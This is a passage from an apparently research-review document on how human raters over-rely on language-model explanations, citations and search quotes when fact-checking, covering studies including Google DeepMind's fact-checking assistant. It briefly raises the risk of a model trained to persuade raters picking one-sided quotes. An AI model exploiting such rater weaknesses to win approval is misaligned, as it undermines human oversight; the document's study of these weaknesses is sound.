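In both of those experiments the model wrote its explanation from a source. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested fact-checks that ChatGPT wrote without one. They showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Some saw no fact-check, some saw ChatGPT's reply under every headline, and some could reveal the reply by clicking a button.

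The researchers got the replies by asking GPT-3.5 whether each headline was likely to be true. It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain answers for the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling 3 as true and 4 as false and giving uncertain answers for 13.

The researchers published their main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They expected ChatGPT's replies to improve discernment, which is the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Instead, discernment fell by 4.5 percentage points among people who saw every reply, with a 95% confidence interval from a 10-point fall to a 1-point rise. It hardly changed when the replies were optional.

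A further, unplanned analysis split the headlines by ChatGPT's verdict. Belief in the four true headlines that it called false fell by 12.75 points. Belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points, perhaps because people took "unsure" as a sign that the story might be true. Its correct verdicts on the other 18 false headlines didn't significantly reduce belief in them. People seem to have adopted some of ChatGPT's mistakes without gaining much from its correct verdicts, although the samples of four and two headlines are very small.

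At reviewers' request, DeVerna and colleagues later added a group that read fact-checks written by people. Discernment in that group was 18 points higher than with no fact-check. This doesn't show that people trust human writers more, because the human fact-checks were always right, while ChatGPT recognized only 3 of the 20 true headlines. Most of the gain came from greater belief in true headlines. The human fact-checks also commented on the publisher's reputation, and the researchers collected this group's responses in 2024, a year after the others.

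The participants were also judging news they might have had political feelings about, which is a fairly different task from checking a chatbot's answer as a paid rater. The most relevant finding for raters is that even "unsure" replies can push people towards the wrong answer.

### Arguments for both sides

To reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's explanations, Si and colleagues showed raters two paragraphs by ChatGPT, one arguing that a claim was true and the other that it was false. Raters' accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it had been right, and both changes were statistically significant. Weighting the two new figures by ChatGPT's 78% accuracy gives about 69% overall, a little below raters' accuracy with Wikipedia passages.

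Raters no longer had a single verdict to adopt, so they had to compare the arguments. In 42% of their written reasons, they said one side was more convincing. In another 27%, they noticed that both sides supported the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other one.

Raters lose that clue when a model argues well for a falsehood. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but when arguing for it, ChatGPT repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. The rater had no passage to check either ranking against.

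In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested two-sided arguments on problems that raters mostly couldn't solve themselves. They showed each of 125 high school graduates eight maths, physics or chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, had got half of them right. Raters earned 25 cents for each correct judgment of its answers. Each group of 25 saw something different alongside the answers.

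| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

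False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In Palod and colleagues' figures, it was highest among raters who saw only the answer, which they attribute to those raters' limited knowledge of the subjects. The figures contradict their statement that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. A simpler reading of the figures is that traces and one-sided explanations led raters to accept many more right answers and few or no extra wrong ones.

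Acceptance of wrong answers is a closer measure of over-reliance as defined here. It was about 4 points higher with a one-sided argument than with the answer alone, and 7 points lower with arguments for and against. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so each difference has a standard error of about 7 points. The results are weak evidence, but they point in the same direction as those of Si and colleagues. Acceptance of both right and wrong answers was lower with two-sided arguments than with one-sided ones.

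Raters were also poor judges of which explanations to trust. They said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the actual reasoning traces, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards. When raters found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they didn't, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgments were correct.

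Opposing arguments may give raters little useful information. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that these arguments neither helped raters when the AI was right nor hurt them when it was wrong.

### Passages and an explanation together

Si and colleagues' last group saw the ten passages along with an explanation that cited them. When ChatGPT was right, these raters scored 87%, the same as raters who saw only the explanation. When it was wrong, they scored 43%, compared with 35% for raters who saw only the explanation and 54% for those who saw only the passages. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the explanation saved them no time.

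Si and colleagues write in their introduction that both remedies significantly reduced over-reliance, but the rise from 35% to 43% was not statistically significant in their own test. They also conclude that adding an explanation to the passages brings no benefit, which is too strong a claim for groups of 16. Weighting the two accuracies by how often ChatGPT was right gives about 77% overall for passages with an explanation, compared with 73% for passages alone. The difference could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain.

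When raters in this group rejected a correct explanation, they had misread the passages in 38% of cases. In another 29%, the passages were insufficient and the raters had to guess. One rater accepted the false claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times, despite finding only a couple of tours in the passages. ChatGPT had listed nine tours and written that the passages mentioned no others.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found no sign that explanations increase over-reliance when evidence is easy to access. They showed 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and two evidence documents were a click away. One group saw only the verdict and a certainty score. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. For each claim, people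 chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

People used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts with no explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. The differences between the groups were not significant. Explanations did reduce checking. People opened all the evidence 83% of the time without an explanation and 55% to 57% of the time with one.

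Everyone in this experiment saw the system's verdict, so the experiment can't show how much the verdict itself swayed people. Participants could also resist a wrong verdict by choosing to do more research, which is easier than declaring the verdict wrong, as raters in the other experiments had to do.

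## Search results and source text shown beside a model's answer

Many chatbots now put links or search results beside their answers so that users can check them. Most experiments on whether this works tested ordinary users from Prolific, not professional raters. The researchers usually planted or chose the errors themselves, so the results show how people respond to wrong answers, not how often current models give them.

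### Supplied results and people's own searches

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar and colleagues (2025) had 560 Prolific users rate the accuracy of text written by a language model. Some of the text was genuine, and some contained minor or major hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. One group saw only the text, another also saw a fixed set of search results, and a third could run its own searches.

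Both groups with search rated hallucinated text lower than the group without it, but neither rated genuine text lower. Ratings of genuine text averaged 3.98 with no search, 3.99 with supplied results and 4.16 when people searched for themselves. Search therefore seems to have helped people tell false text from genuine text, rather than just making them more suspicious of everything.

These are average ratings, though, and a paid rater usually has to judge a response right or wrong. A rise of 0.17 points means fewer false alarms only if it changes the verdict on some genuine text from wrong to right, and we can't tell from an average whether it does.

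About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, so missing facts probably don't explain why supplied results helped less with genuine text. People may read results more closely when they choose the search terms themselves. Those who did their own searches were also more confident in their ratings overall, which is a drawback when a search misleads them.

### Answers that draw on several passages

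A program that selects passages saves people from searching a document, but it may leave out something they need. In Irons and colleagues' experiment with popular science articles, people who saw three passages rejected more correct answers than people who saw the whole article, and an exploratory analysis by type of answer suggests why.

Two of the five answers about each article were simple, such as where the study took place. The other three were lists or summaries, such as the threats to an animal. On simple answers, accuracy was about the same whether people had the article, the passages or a model's explanation. On lists and summaries, people with the whole article did best, and their lead was statistically significant over people with explanations but not over people with passages.

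People shown passages also accepted fewer lists and summaries than people shown the whole article. The program chose the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and these may not cover everything in a long list. Someone who finds support for two threats but not the third has to guess about the third. Irons and colleagues speculate that people in that position tend to reject the answer.

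Explanations had the opposite effect and raised acceptance of lists and summaries. People who read them also reported more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the article and 4.3 for people with passages. They didn't trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. The instructions attributed the explanations to a different AI, so one system's commentary seems to have increased people's trust in another system.

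### Evidence on the same page

In Warren and colleagues' experiment on an AI system's verdicts, the two evidence documents were on the task page. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both for every claim, and only three people opened none.

Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the page, and the system's certainty score in only 31%. People who also saw an explanation of the verdict said they used the evidence in 71% of decisions and the explanation in 61%. Among people who saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, the figures were 65% and 59%, a difference that could be due to chance.

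The uncertainty explanations were sometimes hard to follow. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart and never generate as much energy as went into building it. The system judged this false with 31% certainty. Its explanation listed a sentence denying that a professor had said this as evidence against the claim, and words from the same sentence as evidence for it. One participant called some of the AI's output "very contradictory and confused". Others used the stated reasons for doubt to decide when to trust the system less.

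Warren and colleagues removed the publishers' names so that people wouldn't favor familiar ones. Participants complained about this and looked for other signs of reliability, most often statistics, so hiding the source may reduce bias toward familiar publishers but add a bias toward evidence with numbers. One participant wrote that they would usually side with the AI if the evidence had numbers from respectable sources, although nothing on the page showed where the numbers came from.

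People who trusted the system less tended to use the evidence more, but the correlation was weak (−0.29). The results on trust need some caution because people with more trust used more of the system's verdicts overall, yet the reported correlations within each of the three groups were negative. Both could be true only if the groups differed sharply, and Warren and colleagues found no such difference in trust.

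The wording of the task probably mattered too. An early version asked people whether each claim was true, and in trial sessions with only three participants, they concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers wanted to study reliance on the AI, so they changed the question to whether to use its verdict or do more research, and added a five-minute limit. A project that wants its raters to judge for themselves might prefer the earlier version.

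### Links, explanations and contradictions

Most chatbots link to sources instead of showing the source text. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and explanations separately and together. They gave 308 Prolific users eight questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Replies came with an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither, and every participant saw every combination. The researchers told participants not to do their own searches.

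The table shows how often people's own final answers were correct. The last column gives d′, calculated from those figures by counting disagreement with Theta as a flag.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Accuracy where Theta was right | Accuracy where Theta was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | −0.17 |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 0.10 |

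A negative d′ means that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. It was negative here because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones.

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. They mainly made people more reluctant to disagree, as in Irons and colleagues' experiment. With links, people agreed more often when Theta was right and less often when it was wrong, and d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, rose by about half a point.

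Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on how often the model is right. Adding one raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points where Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where Theta was wrong. If people responded the same way to other models, the explanation would make no overall difference with a model that was right about 57% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 77% with both and 71% with links alone. Copying every answer would score 95%, although people might well disagree with the model less often on questions that weren't chosen to mislead them.

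Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time when it didn't. Contradictions seem to be a useful warning, as they were for Si and colleagues' raters, but people still accepted the wrong answer about seven times in ten. The comparison also rests on only three questions, which people may have found easier for other reasons.

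### Checking against the open web

In everyday use, people can look beyond the links a chatbot gives them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 Prolific users six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button for a Google search, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

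The chatbot's mistakes still affected people's accuracy when they had access to the web. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a correct final answer were almost eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. The researchers detected no relationship between the number of ordinary web pages people opened and their accuracy, either between people or across the questions each person answered.

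People seemed to check mostly out of habit. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 never opened any. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open any. Whether the chatbot was wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked, so they weren't checking where it was most needed. Yazan and colleagues describe checking every question and preferring search results to the chatbot as a form of under-reliance, but a paid rater is supposed to check every answer.

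Yazan and colleagues found that people who visited more AI pages, such as other chatbots or Google's AI summaries, were more accurate. They suggest checking one AI tool against another, but their data support this only weakly, because a person was no more accurate on questions for which they visited more AI pages than usual. People who use several AI tools may simply be better at this kind of task.

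The chatbot's tone may also have affected how often participants agreed with it. About half of them used a version that added emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" to the same answers. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people who used the neutral version, but the effect on their accuracy was not statistically significant.

Everyone in this experiment had both the chatbot and the web, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot made people do worse or whether web access reduced their reliance on it. The researchers also excluded anyone who copied all six of the chatbot's answers and finished in under five minutes, which would have removed some of the most reliant users. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

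### Whether people read the source

Links may have done little in some experiments because people often didn't open them. When Kim and colleagues provided links, people opened at least one only 26% of the time, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports similar behavior in a user study of several chatbots. People clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22%, and the rates for the other systems were no higher. Satisfaction was still high, even with a system whose references were less accurate.

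Warren and colleagues think their participants read more because the documents were on the same page. They add that the explanations cited the documents, and that fact-checking may have seemed more serious than answering trivia. A serious subject isn't enough by itself, because in an earlier experiment they cite, which used health questions, people clicked on only about 7% of links. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) also concludes from earlier research that how a chatbot presents its sources strongly affects whether people check them.

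Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which a participant hadn't opened the aid, and replaced participants who left it unopened for two or more of the three articles. Their results therefore cover only cases in which people opened the aid. A rating project could also log whether raters open the sources, to find those who skip them.

Kim and colleagues' data allow a rough test of whether reading helps. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

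| | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No links shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Links shown, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Links shown, at least one opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People who opened a link judged both right and wrong answers more accurately, and they took about twice as long. Reading may have helped, but people chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with and might have scored higher even without the links.

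Low click rates can't be the whole explanation. People who opened a link still accepted 63% of Theta's wrong answers, and about two thirds of Yazan and colleagues' participants opened at least one ordinary web page, apparently without much benefit. Neither experiment tracked what people did after opening a page, so they may not have read it.

### Whether the source settles the question

Yazan and colleagues deliberately made their questions hard to check on the web. They looked for questions on which sources conflict, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. For example, the chatbot told some people that Venezuela has the second-highest plant biodiversity in South America, after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia article ranked Venezuela higher.

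Participants most often said that they chose an answer because several sources agreed on it. That is usually sensible, but in this study a quick search could easily turn up a page that repeated the chatbot's mistake. Participants did worst on the question on which sources disagreed most, which asked when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. Many sources give Estonia in 2000, but the researchers counted France in 2009 as correct because Estonia's law didn't describe access as a basic right. A person could miss that distinction even after reading several pages carefully.

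So the lack of a relationship between web pages and accuracy is weak evidence about whether search helps on questions that the web answers clearly. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most search results contained a correct answer, and people rated false text lower. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the whole article always contained what people needed, and its advantage was clearest on the lists and summaries that short passages were least likely to cover.

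Kim and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. They checked the linked pages and found them relevant and mostly accurate, yet people who opened one still usually got the question wrong when Theta's answer was wrong. This may be partly because a relevant page doesn't always contain the fact needed to settle the question. For the question about Brazil, two of the three links led to pages about Brazil alone. Someone who opened only those could learn Brazil's population but might not find the continent's.

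Searching online can make people's judgments worse. Yazan and colleagues cite five earlier experiments in which searching made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

The explanation fits most of the evidence, but none of these five studies tested it directly by varying only whether the source contained the decisive fact. Menick and colleagues came closer by varying the quotes shown with the same answers, but their raters judged whether the quotes supported the answers, not whether the answers were true.

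### Whether a link alone makes an answer more credible

Links might also do harm if people treat them as a sign of quality and don't open them. Two experiments on trust support this. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that, in a large, nationally representative US sample, links and citations raised trust in AI search even when they were incorrect or made up. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people asked a website their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised their trust in the answers even when the researchers had taken the citations at random from other people's questions.

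Both results concern how much people said they trusted an answer or a system. Kim and colleagues measured both what people thought of an answer and whether they agreed with it. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's average rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, and their confidence in their own final answers from 4.9 to 5.4. But the share of the time they agreed with Theta fell from 78% to 68%.

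People who saw links but didn't open them were right 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for people who saw no links. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it goes against the idea that unopened links persuade people to accept wrong answers, which would have made the first group do worse. The most suspicious people may have clicked and so dropped out of the group that ignored the links, but that would have lowered the group's score by leaving the more trusting people behind.

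This doesn't show that unopened links are harmless. All of Kim and colleagues' links were real and relevant, so people who opened them had a chance to discover Theta's mistakes. Irrelevant or invented links would remove that chance, while any effect on people's confidence might remain. A rating project that supplies links would therefore need to check that they work and are relevant to the claim, and shouldn't assume that a confident rater has read them.

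In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, people who checked citations reported less trust in the answers. They may have lost trust because of what they found, or they may have checked because they were already doubtful. Yazan and colleagues' results fit the second explanation, since people who trusted chatbots less in general were more likely to open other web pages, although the researchers measured that trust after the task. Their chatbot had instructions to include links with every answer, but the linked pages made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages people opened. Any effect the links had on people's answers therefore came mostly without people reading the linked pages.

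## Which parts of a fact-checking assistant to show: Google DeepMind's ten conditions

Search results and a model's explanation differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell from an experiment comparing them which difference matters. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind partly avoided this problem by building a fact-checking assistant whose output came in separate parts. They showed different parts to different groups of raters, and showed one group none of the output.

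In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the team had results, Bridgers (2024) said that fuller displays might help raters more but also sway their judgments more, so the team would have to check each display for over-reliance.

### How the assistant checks a sentence

Jain and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, on fact-checks that people had written in a fixed format. The assistant checks a sentence such as "The Forth Bridge opened in 1882 and carries trains" in five steps.

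1. It splits the sentence into factual claims, here that the bridge opened in 1882 and that it carries trains.
2. It searches the web for text that supports or contradicts each claim. Each query returns about five results, with a link and a snippet that is usually a couple of sentences long.
3. It picks the most relevant quotes from the snippets and lists them with their links.
4. It writes a short explanation of whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotes, and gives a verdict on the claim.
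5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is. One wrong date is enough to make this sentence inaccurate.

A separate program rejects any output in which a quote doesn't match its snippet word for word, an explanation cites no quote, or a quote goes uncited. As with GopherCite, raters don't have to worry about invented quotes. But the assistant takes quotes from snippets rather than whole pages, so a quote can still lack context.

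To measure the assistant's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence. On average, about 33 of those runs passed the format check. The most common verdict among the valid runs became the assistant's verdict, and the share of valid runs with that verdict became the confidence score. For example, if 20 of 33 valid runs return "accurate", the verdict is "accurate" with 61% confidence. The score can't fall below 50% because there are only two possible verdicts.

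The scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning they roughly matched how often the verdicts were right. But they measure consistency across runs, so the assistant can be confidently wrong if every run finds the same misleading page.

Raters saw the output of only one run. From the runs that had reached the majority verdict, Jain and colleagues chose the one that a reward model scored highest. They had trained this model on people's choices between pairs of fact-checks. The quotes therefore came from a run that had reached the assistant's verdict, even when raters didn't see the verdict.

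### The sentences and the raters

The researchers collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." For each sentence, raters saw the user's question and the whole answer but judged only that sentence.

Three people specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence, and the majority label became the gold label. The researchers dropped any sentence that any of the three thought needed no checking. They reviewed some of the gold labels themselves and found them very accurate. However, a gold label could still rest on a two-to-one vote, and such splits were probably more common on the difficult sentences that matter most here.

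The researchers recruited raters from Prolific and screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The raters completed a short tutorial and had to answer every quiz question correctly before working in one-hour sessions. Their instructions were to put quality before quantity.

All raters could look things up online, so "unaided" means only that a rater worked without the assistant. This makes the study a harder test for an aid than Si and colleagues' experiment, where the instructions discouraged searching. Raters with the assistant also saw several warnings that its output might be wrong or misleading.

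Each group judged sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 75% or less. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences at 62% or less, a cut-off Jain and colleagues chose based on an earlier round of ratings. The assistant was right about 169 of these (60.5%) and wrong about the other 111.

Bridgers had described a "sandwich" in which the assistant is a better fact-checker than the raters, and experts are better than both. That order held for the whole set, on which the assistant scored 87.7% and individual unaided raters 75.1%. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, however, unaided raters scored 67.3% and beat the assistant, so anyone who adopted all its verdicts would have done worse than the average rater working alone.

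### What each group saw

Each of the ten groups had different raters, and the researchers recruited for 256 hours of rating per group. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the groups.

| What raters saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, explanation and verdicts | 69.8% |
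| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% |

A sixth group saw the full display in the fourth row with a confidence score added. Two more groups saw only the overall verdict, one with the score and one without. The last two did not see the verdict but saw the explanation, the confidence score or both. Raters in these five groups were slightly more accurate than unaided raters, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

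Search results with quotes were the only aid that significantly improved accuracy. If they had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with the unaided group, so even if none had any effect, there would be up to about a one-in-five chance of at least one difference this large. The result is encouraging but needs to be replicated.

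Raters who saw quotes did significantly better than those who saw the verdict with a confidence score and those who saw two opposed outputs, but not significantly better than any other aided group, including the one with search results alone. The experiment therefore also doesn't show that quotes are the best aid.

One caption in the paper gives the accuracy of unaided raters as 69.3%, which would reduce the gain from six points to four. The 67.3% in the text is more likely to be right, because it matches the accuracies that Jain and colleagues report separately for sentences the assistant got right and sentences it got wrong.

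Search results alone probably added little because raters could run their own searches. When the assistant showed quotes, it had also picked out the few sentences worth reading. Highlighting likewise showed Krishna and colleagues' raters which text to read, without improving their accuracy, but those raters had only one document to search and already made few mistakes.

The main results are accuracies rather than detection and false-alarm rates, so they don't show whether quotes helped raters catch errors or avoid marking correct sentences as wrong.

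### Where the assistant was right and where it was wrong

The full display and the quotes look more different once the sentences are split by whether the assistant's verdict was right.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the assistant was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, explanation and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

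The 45% is calculated from the 69.8% overall accuracy and the 86% accuracy where the assistant was right. In their own analysis, Jain and colleagues found that the drop from the unaided level was significant. Raters with quotes did significantly better than unaided raters where the assistant was right, and about the same where it was wrong.

Among the 169 sentences that the assistant judged correctly, an average rater with quotes would get about 14 more right than an unaided rater, and among the other 111, about 3 more. With the full display, the rater would get about 25 more right in the first group and about 18 fewer in the second. Si and colleagues' raters showed much the same pattern with ChatGPT's explanations.

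Raters in every group still relied too little on the assistant. Those shown the full display were wrong about 14% of the sentences that the assistant got right, and those shown quotes were wrong about 21%.

By a rough estimate, if the assistant were more accurate and raters kept the accuracies in the table, the full display would be the best choice only when the assistant was right about 74% to 76% of the time. Raters who saw quotes would be more accurate below that range, and the assistant's verdicts alone would be more accurate above it. A display that helps mainly by getting raters to agree with the assistant has little to offer when the assistant is accurate enough to use alone.

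### Verdicts and confidence scores

Jain and colleagues found significant over-reliance with three displays: the full display without a confidence score, the full display with one, and the overall verdict with one. They didn't find it with the verdict alone or with the two displays that withheld the verdict.

This is weak evidence that a verdict on its own is harmless. At least one of the displays without significant over-reliance had an estimated drop almost as large as that for the verdict with a confidence score. The difference between the full displays and the quotes is much clearer than the differences among the short displays.

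Leaving out the verdict may not hide much either, because an explanation of why a claim is false reveals the conclusion. Raters can adopt that conclusion without seeing the word "inaccurate". Quotes leave more of the judging to the rater.

Raters over-relied on verdicts shown with confidence scores, which is surprising because the scores gave them reason to doubt those verdicts. They saw each score as a percentage and as low, medium or high. None of the 280 sentences had a score above 62%, and the researchers' example labels 65% as low.

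People respond to such scores in some settings. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants used 63% of the system's verdicts when its certainty was above 50% and 47% when it was below. One of that system's scores was 31%, which may be a clearer warning than a score above 50%. Jain and colleagues' raters saw only scores between 50% and 75%, so they had little to compare, and they may have taken a score above 50% as a reason to accept the verdict.

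### Two answers side by side

Only the group that saw two opposed outputs scored below unaided raters, although the difference could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues designed this display as a simple form of debate, with one output arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The display had no significant effect either when the assistant was right or when it was wrong, so raters may have ignored it.

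This display may have put raters off because it was twice as long as the next longest. The researchers also hadn't trained the assistant to argue both sides. It had reached both conclusions without being told to. On these sentences, at least 38% of the valid runs disagreed with the majority, and the researchers took the best-scoring output from each side. Si and colleagues, by contrast, had asked ChatGPT to argue for each answer.

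*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a later study led by Jain, tested a shorter display. Raters saw the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a brief explanation of each. The questions covered factual knowledge, long passages, reasoning and spotting deception. On 122 questions where the model was least confident, raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% without the aid to 38.3% with it, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

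Raters gained 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and only the first gain was significant. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't fit the definition used here, because raters did no worse with the aid than without it on the questions the model got wrong. Most of the benefit did come from adopting correct suggestions.

Raters who were shown two answers tended to stick with the first and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on tedious questions, where raters used them as a shortcut. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving raters something specific to look for in a long text.

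The same study tried splitting the work between GPT-5-mini and raters. The model broke each question into smaller ones and answered them, and raters took over those where its confidence was below 80%. The model then combined the answers into a final one. Among the questions the model was least confident about, this raised accuracy by 10 points on factual questions that need a web search and by 25 points on questions about long passages, but lowered it by almost 42 points on the few graduate-level science questions.

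The method didn't help raters spot deception, because the model split up the topic of the conversation instead of the question of whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. Given a conversation about gardening, it wrote questions about gardening. A fact-checking assistant can fail similarly when it lists the claims to check, since a rater who follows the list may overlook a claim it leaves out. Jain and colleagues warned their raters that some claims might be missing.

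Xu and colleagues found no sign that raters in this condition did better only where the model was right. They suggest that this is because raters didn't see the model's answers, but elsewhere in the paper they write that raters saw its proposed answers to the smaller questions. Until this contradiction is resolved, we can't tell whether hiding the answers explains the finding.

### Sound quotes behind a wrong verdict

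Jain and colleagues point out a weakness in their measure of over-reliance. They sorted the sentences by whether the assistant's verdict was right, but a wrong verdict can be based on sound quotes. In the Forth Bridge example, the assistant might find a quote that dates the opening to 4 March 1890, misread it and call the sentence accurate. A rater who saw only the quote would then have good evidence without the assistant's bad argument, which the full display would include.

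This could be why showing quotes did no detectable harm when the assistant's verdict was wrong. The assistant can also reach the right verdict from quotes that don't settle the question.

The 64.0% accuracy with quotes therefore doesn't measure how raters respond to misleading evidence. Testing that would require labeling the quotes themselves as fair or misleading, then comparing aided with unaided raters on each kind. The experiment does show that when the assistant's verdict was wrong, the quotes it picked didn't, on average, make raters noticeably less accurate than they were alone.

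A different assistant might pick worse quotes. Nakano and colleagues worried that models could learn to find quotes that convince raters. Jain and colleagues' assistant learned mainly by imitating people's fact-checks, and the reward model only helped choose which of its outputs to show. Training that directly rewarded the assistant for persuading raters could make its quotes more one-sided, even if every quote were accurate.

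### Paying raters for accuracy

Raters may have followed wrong verdicts because they had little reason to check them. To test this, Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with new raters and offered a bonus equal to the hourly rate to anyone who completed at least six ratings with at least 80% accuracy.

| What raters saw | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|
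| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Search results, quotes, explanation and verdicts | 69.8% | 67.1% |

None of these changes was statistically significant. But the bonus seemed to help unaided raters with the harder sentences, the ones the assistant got wrong. Their accuracy on these rose from about 61% to 67%, which was barely significant.

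Raters with the full display still over-relied on the assistant when they could earn a bonus. On sentences the assistant got wrong, they did worse than unaided raters, and the estimated gap was larger than without the bonus, partly because the unaided raters had improved. Raters shown quotes again showed no sign of over-relying on the assistant, but their overall advantage over unaided raters fell to 3.5 points and was no longer significant. The researchers ran the two aided bonus groups a week after the unaided one, so small differences between the aided and unaided groups may have other causes.

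In an earlier experiment, higher pay reduced over-reliance on AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had 114 people solve difficult mazes with an AI that sometimes chose the wrong exit. Each person earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, and people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers at the higher rate.

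Differences between the payment schemes could matter. The maze solvers could compare the two rates and were paid for every correct maze. The fact-checkers had to reach 80% to earn a bonus, but the average rater scored under 70% on the hardest sentences, so some may have thought they couldn't earn it.

Also, anyone who traces a maze carefully can find the exit, but a rater can spend a long time on a factual claim without finding a source that settles it. When extra effort may not help, the assistant's verdict remains tempting even if accuracy is worth more.

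This may also explain why explanations reduced over-reliance in the maze experiment, while over-reliance was higher with Jain and colleagues' full display. The maze explanation was a highlighted path, and anyone could check whether it went through a wall. In a small exploratory study, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the path turn blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. A written argument about a factual claim has no similarly visible error unless it contradicts itself.

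### Time per sentence

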